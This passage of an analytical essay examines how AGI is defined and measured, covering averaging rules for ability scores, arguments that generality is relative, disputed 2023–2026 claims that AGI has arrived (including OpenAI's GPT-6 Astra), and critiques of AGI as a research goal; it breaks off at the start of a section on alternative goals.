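The s terms are the scores, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. AGI(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1, becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls without limit, AGI(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure is the average of AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

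| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(The 58% is one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' own total.)

GPT-5 therefore appears to be more than halfway to AGI, a quarter of the way or at zero, depending on the rule. The middle figures are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on how zeros are replaced. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one thousandth, which human graders working with whole points can't distinguish from one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31%.

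Fourati also argues that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason for them to match those on another scale.

His main argument is still a good one, because the average can hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

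The right rule depends on how abilities combine in the work we want done. If a firm needs a system to answer separate questions about law, mathematics and travel, a weighted average makes sense, with each subject weighted by its share of the questions, because a mistake about travel doesn't spoil an answer about law. If the firm needs a system to run a six-month project, a rule that gives a result closer to the lowest score is better, because a system that forgets what the client decided will fail however well it writes. Thomson's theory and process overlap theory differ in much the same way about how human abilities combine.

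To help choose a rule, researchers could measure the profiles of many systems, set them a range of real jobs and see which rule best predicts success. Burnell and colleagues say that such work, which would link the faculties to practical performance, still has to be done. Fourati appeals instead to the positive manifold, but that doesn't establish how a mind that is good at one thing and hopeless at another would perform.

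A strict rule has weaknesses too. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index that takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or tool use, and requires it to pass a threshold in every family. One badly designed test could therefore give an excellent system a low score. The result also depends heavily on which abilities are included, so adding a sense of smell would reduce every language model's score to zero.

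These disputes affect measurements of how close we are to AGI more than the definition of AGI. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under any averaging rule, so a definition that requires full marks needs a list of abilities and pass marks, but no weights. GPT-5 also ranks above GPT-4 whatever the weights, because it scored higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three.

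### Is generality relative?

Angshul Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that these choices can't be avoided even in principle. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. Without these, he says, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined.

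His AGI must satisfy nine conditions, or axioms. Five concern generality. The agent must succeed at nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution, adapt to a new task with limited practice, benefit from experience on other tasks, combine tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes. The other four require it to pursue goals on its own, gain from using tools, know how likely it is to succeed, and obey constraints. The condition for breadth is:

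P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn at random from the distribution

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the tolerated failure rate. If θ is 70% and δ is 5%, the agent must score at least 70% on at least 95% of tasks.

Some of the axioms are odd. For example, an agent that did every task perfectly without tools would not be AGI by Majumdar's definition, because tools could not improve its performance. But the main argument needs only the axiom about breadth.

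Majumdar first proves that an agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof picks a task the agent does well and one it does badly, then builds two distributions, each with all the probability on one of those tasks. But a distribution with a single task is what people mean by narrow, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent could count as AGI under one broad distribution and not under another.

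He then argues that even "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can overturn the verdict. His proof doesn't support this, because it moves more probability onto failed tasks than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks and the limit is 5%. Moving 2% of the probability onto tasks it fails raises its failure rate to about 3%, so it still passes. Only a shift of more than about 4% could make it fail the test. Arbitrarily small changes can therefore overturn the verdict only for an agent right at the limit. A similar theorem about robustness has the same gap, since its proof counts any chance of a large drop in performance as a breach, even though the axiom allows some chance of one.

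Another theorem is that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, which is the lowest-score rule again. Majumdar concludes that no distribution-independent standard of AGI can exist. This holds for families of tasks so varied that every agent fails at something, such as the family of all computable tasks, but not for the three abilities in the earlier example. System B averages 65 however we weight them, so it meets a standard of 60 under every distribution.

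Finally, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, to argue that no program can correctly decide, from the description of every possible agent, whether that agent is AGI. The theorem also implies that no program can decide, for every possible piece of software, whether it will ever produce a particular error, yet companies still test software before releasing it. If an agent passes 300 tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution, we can be fairly confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This test covers only the stated distribution, so it is compatible with Majumdar's further result that no finite sample can settle the matter for all distributions at once.

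Any measure of general intelligence is relative, but most of the stronger claims don't follow from that. In other fields, people handle relativity by fixing a standard. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route, the load and the driver, so regulators compare cars on a standard driving cycle. Carmakers may tune their engines to that cycle, much as AI companies can train for a benchmark.

The verdict's dependence on the chosen distribution would be a serious defect if distributions that were equally reasonable for the purpose kept giving different verdicts. Testers can address this by stating the distribution and the budget, then reporting how much the result changes under sensible alternatives. They should include the budget because a change of harness alone can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

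### What a stipulated definition settles

A definition that lists tasks and pass marks removes ambiguity for everyone who adopts it. If a company announced a score of 100% on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, readers would know what the company meant by AGI, even if they preferred another definition.

It also greatly reduces vagueness. Graders would argue over whether a model deserved one point or two for planning a journey, rather than over what counts as "most cognitive tasks". Better tests can narrow that disagreement further, and a margin of error can express what is left.

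Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they reject Levels of AGI as infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform so well at so many tasks. That would be right if the range of tasks were unlimited, but a stated list is finite, and some person already reaches the human pass mark for each task on it. Any one adult would miss several of these marks, so we can't point to an educated adult as proof that one mind can pass. But if separate programs could each reach the mark on one ability, a single system that contained them all and sent each task to the right one would reach every mark.

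That bundle of programs would also pass without having anything we would call a single capacity, so stipulating a definition doesn't show that AGI is one thing. The bundle might do badly at tasks that need several abilities at once, so Burnell and colleagues have good reason to include problem solving and social cognition. A stronger check would be whether high-scoring systems also do well on tasks that nobody considered when drawing up the list. If they don't, the score measures little beyond performance on the listed abilities.

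Even an exact human standard is arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, Burnell and colleagues chose adults who had finished secondary school, and Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults. No experiment could show that one of these is correct. Aguilera Briones adds that it matters who makes the choice, and compares a definition written by a company that gains from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Google DeepMind wants independent auditors to check the tasks and results in its framework, but it chose the ten faculties and the human standard itself.

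## Why do experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived?

Claims that AGI already exists are a useful test of whether the term has a clear enough meaning. If it does, people who know the same facts about a machine should mostly agree on whether it qualifies. But in 2023 and several times in 2026, well-informed people announced that AGI had arrived, and other well-informed people rejected the claim within days.

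### General but weak

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig make an early and detailed case that AGI has arrived. They compare the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it with loops and conditions, which made it general-purpose in a way earlier machines were not. Similarly, the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they count the models as general in five ways: the models could discuss any topic people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sound as well as text, use dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks that were new to them.

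The last of these matters most to their argument. If a user explains that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, a model can try to list some, such as "give" and "take", although nobody trained it to. The writer Robin Sloan made a similar point in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Developers trained every earlier landmark system, from the Perceptron to AlphaFold, for a particular purpose, but language models turned out to be useful for far more than the purpose they were trained for.

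The comparison with ENIAC is only partly apt. Engineers know exactly which property makes a computer general-purpose, because any machine with loops, conditions and enough memory can run any program. Nobody has found such a property for minds. A system could accept every instruction and still fail at nearly all of them, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claim that the models were competent at almost any information task that people can do, provided that someone can put it into words and measure the result. That claim was generous in 2023, since Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning. Requiring a measurable result also excludes much of the open-ended office work at which models still fell short in late 2026.

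Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long line of breathless predictions. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), accused it of "hype and moving goalposts". Much of the dispute was about the word "AGI", but Marcus also disagreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about how to build a capable machine. He held that a robust AI would need machinery for manipulating symbols, while they held that neural networks can learn to use symbols by themselves.

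In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra provided new evidence on that question by keeping compact symbolic notes on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating". But if the network learned to do this without purpose-built machinery, it is also what his opponents had predicted. Outsiders can't check whether it did because, as Marcus complained, they know little about how Astra works.

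### The case in *Nature*

By February 2026, defenders of the claim that AGI had arrived could cite much better models. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that by reasonable standards it does. They start from what we accept as evidence of intelligence in people. We don't expect one person to be good at everything or never to make mistakes, so they think it unfair to demand either of a machine.

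They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in a University of California article: ordinary conversation and schoolwork; expert performance across many fields; and revolutionary discoveries and consistent superiority to the best humans. They argue that machines have reached the first two tiers and need not reach the third, because people don't have to reach it either.

Chen and colleagues answer critics who say that models only parrot their training text by pointing out that models solve new mathematics problems. This answer has become stronger since, most obviously with the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in October. They answer critics who point to invented facts by saying that people have false memories too. That answer is weaker, because an employer cares how often an assistant invents things and whether anyone can tell when it has, not just whether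 people do it too.

They set aside the view that not even humans have general intelligence, calling it coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Their argument therefore doesn't count against Gopnik or LeCun, who hold views of that kind.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus replied in *Turing cycles* (2026) that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip matters because they accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, so a machine could have a fair amount of it, as a ten-year-old does, without being what companies have promised under the name AGI. Magnus also disputes some details of their argument, but his main disagreement is about which question to ask, not about what the models can do.

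### An era without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, its president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged at the press briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Before the launch, he had told Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

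In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history rather than a measurement. The first smartphone began an era even though it lacked many features of today's phones. If Bauschard is right, nobody can check Brockman's claim yet.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia head Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already said so in March, citing the popularity of AI agents. In August he had called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That remark makes the term almost meaningless, because an intelligence that exists only for certain tasks is narrow rather than general.

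Since neither man had offered a test, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed. It found none that researchers generally accept. For the oldest, Turing's imitation game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Some of the other proposals, such as Wozniak's coffee test, require a robot, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have suggested. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were uneven:

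| Benchmark | Type of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional work | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but their order fits Wu's observation in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) that Astra does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer.

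The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it.

The most obvious test was OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of such work.

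### Ten tasks and a bet

One test on the AGI Society's list is the subject of a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If a panel of judges finds that AI systems can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Purely as a gamble, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks the AI systems have more than about a 91% chance of succeeding.

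Seven of the tasks are things that some people do at work or for pleasure:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without making anything up
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
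- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

A system that could do only the first seven tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list would fail their test. They drew the list from essays in which Marcus had proposed criteria both for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans, so it tests level of ability as well as breadth. The AGI Society reports that they regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and that seems right. But a system that fell short of eight only because it couldn't write at a Pulitzer level could still be general by most definitions.

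*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On the day of Astra's release, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. That claim was harder to defend by the end of October. Astra's formal check of the Navier–Stokes proof is close to one of the tasks, though the bet requires a system that can handle arbitrary proofs. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis could reasonably be called a discovery of the highest rank.

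### Is the argument about the machine or the word?

Other critics had different reasons for not using the term AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a human and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. Goertzel said that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark.

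For Marcus, the key question was how robust Astra's abilities are. Figures from Huxiu support his concern. Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed at least 80% of the time.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against.

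Only some of these people disagree with Brockman, Huang or Agüera y Arcas about what the systems can do:

| Opponents | What they disagree about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and ARC Prize | The word, since both accept the ARC-AGI-3 results | Agreeing on a definition |
| Brockman and Walsh | The machine | Giving Astra tasks that eight-year-olds can do |
| Brockman and Marcus | Mostly the machine, and how reliable it is | Open-ended tests, including the ten tasks |
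| Brockman and Goertzel | Both: whether Astra is creative, and whether AGI has to be | A test of creativity, then a definition |
| Agüera y Arcas and Bach | The word, since both know how much text the models need | Deciding whether efficient learning is essential |
| Huang and Rebecca Johnson | Whether anyone can apply the word yet | A definition that researchers accept |

Bach and Goertzel also set the bar higher than it first appears. Bach's ideal system would learn much better than humans do, which would make it superhuman. Astra does nothing that Goertzel couldn't do himself, but a system can be human-level without surpassing him. The missing creative spark is a better objection to calling Astra human-level, if ordinary people have that creativity and Astra lacks it.

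### Raising the bar and lowering it

Defenders of AI have long complained that people stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an "odd paradox", and it is now known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognising speech were central problems for AI until programs could do them reliably, and then people came to see those programs as ordinary software. Chen and colleagues make the same complaint about sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success".

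It can be reasonable to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough, so it made sense to stop using chess as a test. But this reasoning works best for programs that do one thing. When a single system writes software, learns unfamiliar games and checks proofs, a critic can explain away each ability separately, but those explanations don't account for one system having all of them, which is what "general" was supposed to mean.

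Others suspect the opposite, that companies loosen the definition of AGI so that they can claim to have met it. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading labs now try to erase it. TechSpot notes that Huang praised Astra partly for having needed more than 100,000 of Nvidia's own chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) reports that by October he was calling "superintelligence" a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence", though OpenAI had no plans to rename itself.

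Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that sceptics are motivated by loyalty to rival theories, a desire for humans to be special, and worry about the economic consequences. Both sides may have such motives, but these don't settle who is right. Asking who stated a criterion before seeing the results is more useful. Marcus and Brundage did, and so did ARC Prize when it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI also stated one in its 2018 charter, but its president didn't use it when he welcomed the AGI era.

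### An empty word, or a region with vague borders?

On one reading, the dispute shows that AGI is an empty concept. ARC Prize and Brockman described the same results in different words, so the term "AGI" seems to add nothing to the results. A scientist who already knew everything Astra could do would learn nothing more from being told whether it was AGI.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers a more charitable reading. He compares AGI to a region that is a clear destination from far away but has vague borders up close. Someone driving from Paris to the Alps knows which way to go, even though the Alps don't begin at an exact point. Toner makes much the same point by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud.

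These readings lead us to expect different things. If the term "AGI" is empty, verdicts should depend almost entirely on who is speaking, not on the machine, and should not converge as machines improve. If AGI is a region, people should agree about machines far outside it. As machines improve, they should meet more of the definitions, until nearly everyone accepts that some machine is inside the region.

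The first two of Irving's expectations have held up fairly well. Nobody in this dispute thinks Deep Blue was AGI. The language models of 2023 met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard and few others, while Astra also learned new games about as efficiently as people do, which is much closer to what Chollet asks for. The third expectation has not happened, and Huang's talk of AGI for certain tasks supports the other side. A better test would be to collect definitions published before 2023 and have independent graders apply each one to the best model of every year since. If the number of definitions satisfied rose steadily, the term "AGI" would be vague but still meaningful.

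A steady rise could still mislead us about how closely related the definitions are. The stars of a constellation look close together from Earth but can be very far apart. Definitions of AGI may likewise have seemed to describe one goal only because every machine was so far from meeting any of them. The first claims that AGI had arrived date from 2023, and at the end of 2026 machines had still not met some of the other definitions. If they meet most of the rest within a few years, Irving's region is a good description. If machines do most paid work long before they can learn as efficiently as a child, or the other way round, the definitions described separate goals all along.

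Huxiu's essay argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because people would stop arguing if a machine had crossed the line. This doesn't follow if the line is vague, since people can reasonably disagree about a machine on either side of it. Gallie's theory predicts that they will keep disagreeing even when they know all the facts. If experts were as divided as they are today over a machine that could do every job and learn every skill that people can, that would count heavily against Irving.

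The argument may not end with a dramatic moment. Wu reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing economic growth, with no turning point visible even in hindsight. Others expect growth to explode, a prediction we can test without agreeing on what AGI means. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' argument that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise before such a boom arrives. People who expect to soon be much richer have less reason to save, and firms have more reason to borrow. Markets reacted little to Huang's announcement. That is some evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but it doesn't show whether Astra is AGI, because a machine could match an educated adult without causing a boom.

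## Does aiming at AGI harm research, and what could replace it?

A field's goals affect which projects get money, computing power and attention, so adopting AGI as the goal could do more harm to research than years of argument about whether AGI has arrived. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, argues that AGI is a bad choice of goal. It describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and contends that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

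### The six traps

People who use the same word tend to assume they share a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the illusion of consensus, and they find it in most journalism and marketing about AGI, where writers repeat claims without asking what the speaker means. They don't object to contested terms as such. Researchers who study privacy and fairness also disagree about what those words mean, but they know they disagree, and open disagreement about privacy has helped the concept adapt to new technology.

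Vague concepts also make results hard to refute, a trap Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". In one example, researchers built a model that could link objects in a picture to the wider scene, and described this as evidence of "imagination" without considering whether it matched human imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that much machine-learning research is exploration presented as confirmation. Researchers who are exploring can look for anything interesting, but those who claim to confirm a hypothesis should have stated it in advance. It is easy to describe almost any result afterwards as progress towards AGI.

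Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as their example of presuming value-neutrality, which means treating a choice of values as purely technical. They regard intelligence as partly a value judgement, but Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for whether success in an environment is worth having.

In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. The field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips designed for parallel processing happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI for reducing scientific and social questions to economic value. They also criticise the race for top benchmark scores, which bring researchers prestige and money even when they are a poor guide to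 how a model will perform in use. They suspect that Chollet's ARC tests now encourage the same race.

Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that will take more work to fix later. Generality debt, by analogy, means putting off deciding what a system is for by calling it general. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, and success on data it has never seen. A developer who promises generality without choosing among these can't test whether a system has it.

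The last trap, normalised exclusion, is leaving people out when goals are chosen. Photo software from large companies labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that the problem remained more than eight years later. Journalists often repeat claims that AI will replace the experts in some field without consulting any of them. Cost excludes others, since even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies.

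The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should state highly specific goals. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and spread its computing power more evenly among them. Users, data annotators, experts from other disciplines and people affected by the technology should help choose the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better would solve the problems. They argue that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it offers a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" would attract hype however carefully anyone defined them. But they admit they can't rule out an approach that keeps the goal and reduces the problems, and they say Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI does some of this.

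### Scope, money and status

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. Engineers normally specify a product's purpose and conditions of use, such as a lift's maximum load, then test it under those conditions. A system meant to do anything in any environment has no such limits to test against. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their conclusion that the pursuit of AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe", because nobody can design tests to determine what people should and shouldn't use them for. Much of Gebru and Torres's paper traces the ambition to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on that history.

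One answer is to limit the use instead of the system. Manufacturers test the lift or drill that contains an electric motor, but nobody certifies the motor for every possible purpose. A hospital could likewise test a general model on summarising patients' notes and allow staff to use it only for that. This doesn't help with a chatbot that takes any request from the public. Its developer can sample real requests and estimate how often the chatbot fails, but the estimate holds only while people keep asking for the same kinds of thing. So Gebru and Torres are right about open-ended products, but their objection would apply equally to a company that sold one without ever mentioning AGI.

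Hanna and Bender argue that the vagueness of "AGI" helps people who are raising money. In January 2025, at the launch of the Stargate data-centre project with President Trump, SoftBank head Masayoshi Son said that "AGI is coming very, very soon". He said superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. Investors would find it hard to show later that such a promise had been broken. Hanna and Bender add that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about AI's carbon emissions by saying that AGI will solve climate change.

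These examples show that people use the term when they ask for money and patience, but they don't show that its vagueness persuades anyone. Investors could also see how many people were using chatbots. Dropping the term might not change much, since Bender makes a similar complaint about "AI". That label covers chess programs, translation software, recommendation systems and image generators, and she says lumping them together is part of the sales pitch because it suggests they are all one technology.

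Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin worked in AI when "AGI" came into use. She told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative", because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims. Some of those limited aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance the whole field. She is right about the value of narrow work. Google researchers also first developed the network design behind today's language models for a narrow task, translating text. But the insult probably did narrow research little harm at the time, because narrow work dominated the field in the early 2000s and researchers like Goertzel were the outsiders.

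Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argues that nobody can give AGI a useful definition. His best attempt is a system that can do, say, 90% of the economically important tasks that don't involve handling physical objects. It should need little instruction and compete with an average professional on quality, speed and cost.

He then argues that this definition fails too, because the important tasks keep changing. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetting was a trade until desktop publishing. If the definition refers to whatever work matters at the time, Togelius says, we have already reached AGI several times. If it refers to the work that mattered in January 2025, AGI will mean something else a year later. If it also covers all future work, we would have to wait decades to learn whether a system qualified.

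The definition may still be useful despite these objections. The printing press took over one job, and no past invention could do 90% of the work of its day. Using a list of tasks from a particular date is no stranger than measuring inflation with a basket of goods, which economists update as people's habits change. Testers can also invent new tasks now, as ARC Prize does, to see how a system copes with new work.

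Togelius is more convincing about how people use the term AGI. It suggests a single thing that will arrive on a particular date, but there is little evidence that general intelligence is one quantity or that it would arrive in a single event. One listener may imagine a robot and another a godlike being, when the speaker only means a language model that writes very good code. Togelius advises writers to name the abilities they have in mind. He recommends following the example of an essay on "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which avoids the term AGI and discusses particular fields in detail.

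### Mechanisms and evidence

Most of these arguments describe how the goal could do harm. Showing that it has done harm would require a comparison, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AGI aggravates the traps, not that it created them. Several of their examples have little to do with AGI. The photo software was a narrow product, and the long neglect of neural networks began decades before anyone used the term "AGI". Researchers chase top scores on narrow benchmarks too.

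The closest the paper comes to a documented case of harm is a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that a language model's internal states encode places and dates. Altmeyer and colleagues criticised Gurnee and Tegmark for making inflated claims, which the vague term "world model" made easier. One disputed study is not enough to show that pursuing AGI lowers research standards in general.

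A better test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect papers that present their results as progress towards AGI and match each with a paper on a similar model that makes no such claim. Reviewers who didn't know which was which could then check each paper for a hypothesis stated in advance, and others could try to reproduce the results. If the AGI papers did worse, that would support the charge of bad science. The effect on funding would be harder to measure, since nobody knows what investors would have funded without the promise of AGI.

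Surveys offer some evidence about what researchers want. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a survey of 475 people. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. However, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

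The first result describes respondents' priorities, not their daily work, so it doesn't support TechSpot's claim that only 23% of researchers "are focused on directly pursuing AGI". The two options are also compatible, just as a drug company can search for a cure while insisting that it be safe.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI. If the share for AGI was between those two, the 77% comes from about 150 to 260 people, who may have had unusually strong views. Only about 90 people in the whole sample came from corporate research, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in the companies that spend the most on AGI.

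Even so, the result supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' claim that the field has no consensus on AGI as its goal. Most of these researchers don't seem to share the goal, so it is less likely to have distorted most academic research, except through funding.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, asking 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only about 5% named hype, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for the effect on jobs. The question asked for only one worry, so many of the others may also have thought hype harmful.

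### How exact does a goal have to be?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the complaint about definitions in 2013 by arguing that a rough working definition is often good enough to begin with. People did useful mathematics for thousands of years before anyone could say exactly what a number is, and engineers made progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as self-driving.

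The self-driving car is the closer comparison, because engineers were trying to build it. It also suggests that a rough definition stops being enough when a product goes on sale. Engineers could improve steering and braking without defining "self-driving", but drivers and regulators had to know which tasks a partly automated car would handle. Engineers then drew up the levels of automation that later inspired Levels of AGI.

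Temperature shows how a loose concept can become exact. In the early seventeenth century people could feel that some things were hotter than others, and they noticed that air and liquids expanded when heated. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at two fixed points could differ by several degrees in between, and nobody could tell which was right without a thermometer they already trusted. Over two centuries, researchers kept the instruments that gave the most consistent readings and used them to develop a theory of heat. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used that theory to propose a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

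This history is only partly encouraging for AGI. Researchers discovered that the everyday idea of heat covered two quantities, now called heat and temperature. Melting ice, for example, takes in heat while its temperature stays the same. The range of tasks a system can do and how efficiently it learns could likewise need separate measures and names. And some loose concepts, such as phlogiston, never become exact.

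Early thermometers usually agreed about which of two things was hotter, and this helped researchers improve them. Tests of AI show similar agreement about which of two models is more capable only when one is far ahead of the other.

### What the generalists built

Supporters of AGI can also point out that DeepMind and OpenAI aimed at general systems when most researchers did not, and that their models became broadly capable. An early example was Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, DeepMind hypothesized that it could train one agent to do many tasks and then adapt it to more with little extra data. Gato could stack shapes about as well as the best system designed for that task, although its conversation and picture captions were rudimentary.

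This record is good evidence that aiming at AGI doesn't prevent progress, but weaker evidence that the aim produced it. Goertzel pursued AGI for longer than either company without building anything of comparable breadth, and the two companies had far more money and computing power. To separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the money, we would need to compare them with an equally well-funded laboratory that aimed at something else.

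The record also counts against the claim that a general goal crowds out specialised work. AlphaFold, for example, came from DeepMind.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think the field should have a guiding goal other than AGI. It is fair to judge their proposal by the three standards they use to reject definitions of AGI: a goal must be feasible, consistent and assessable.

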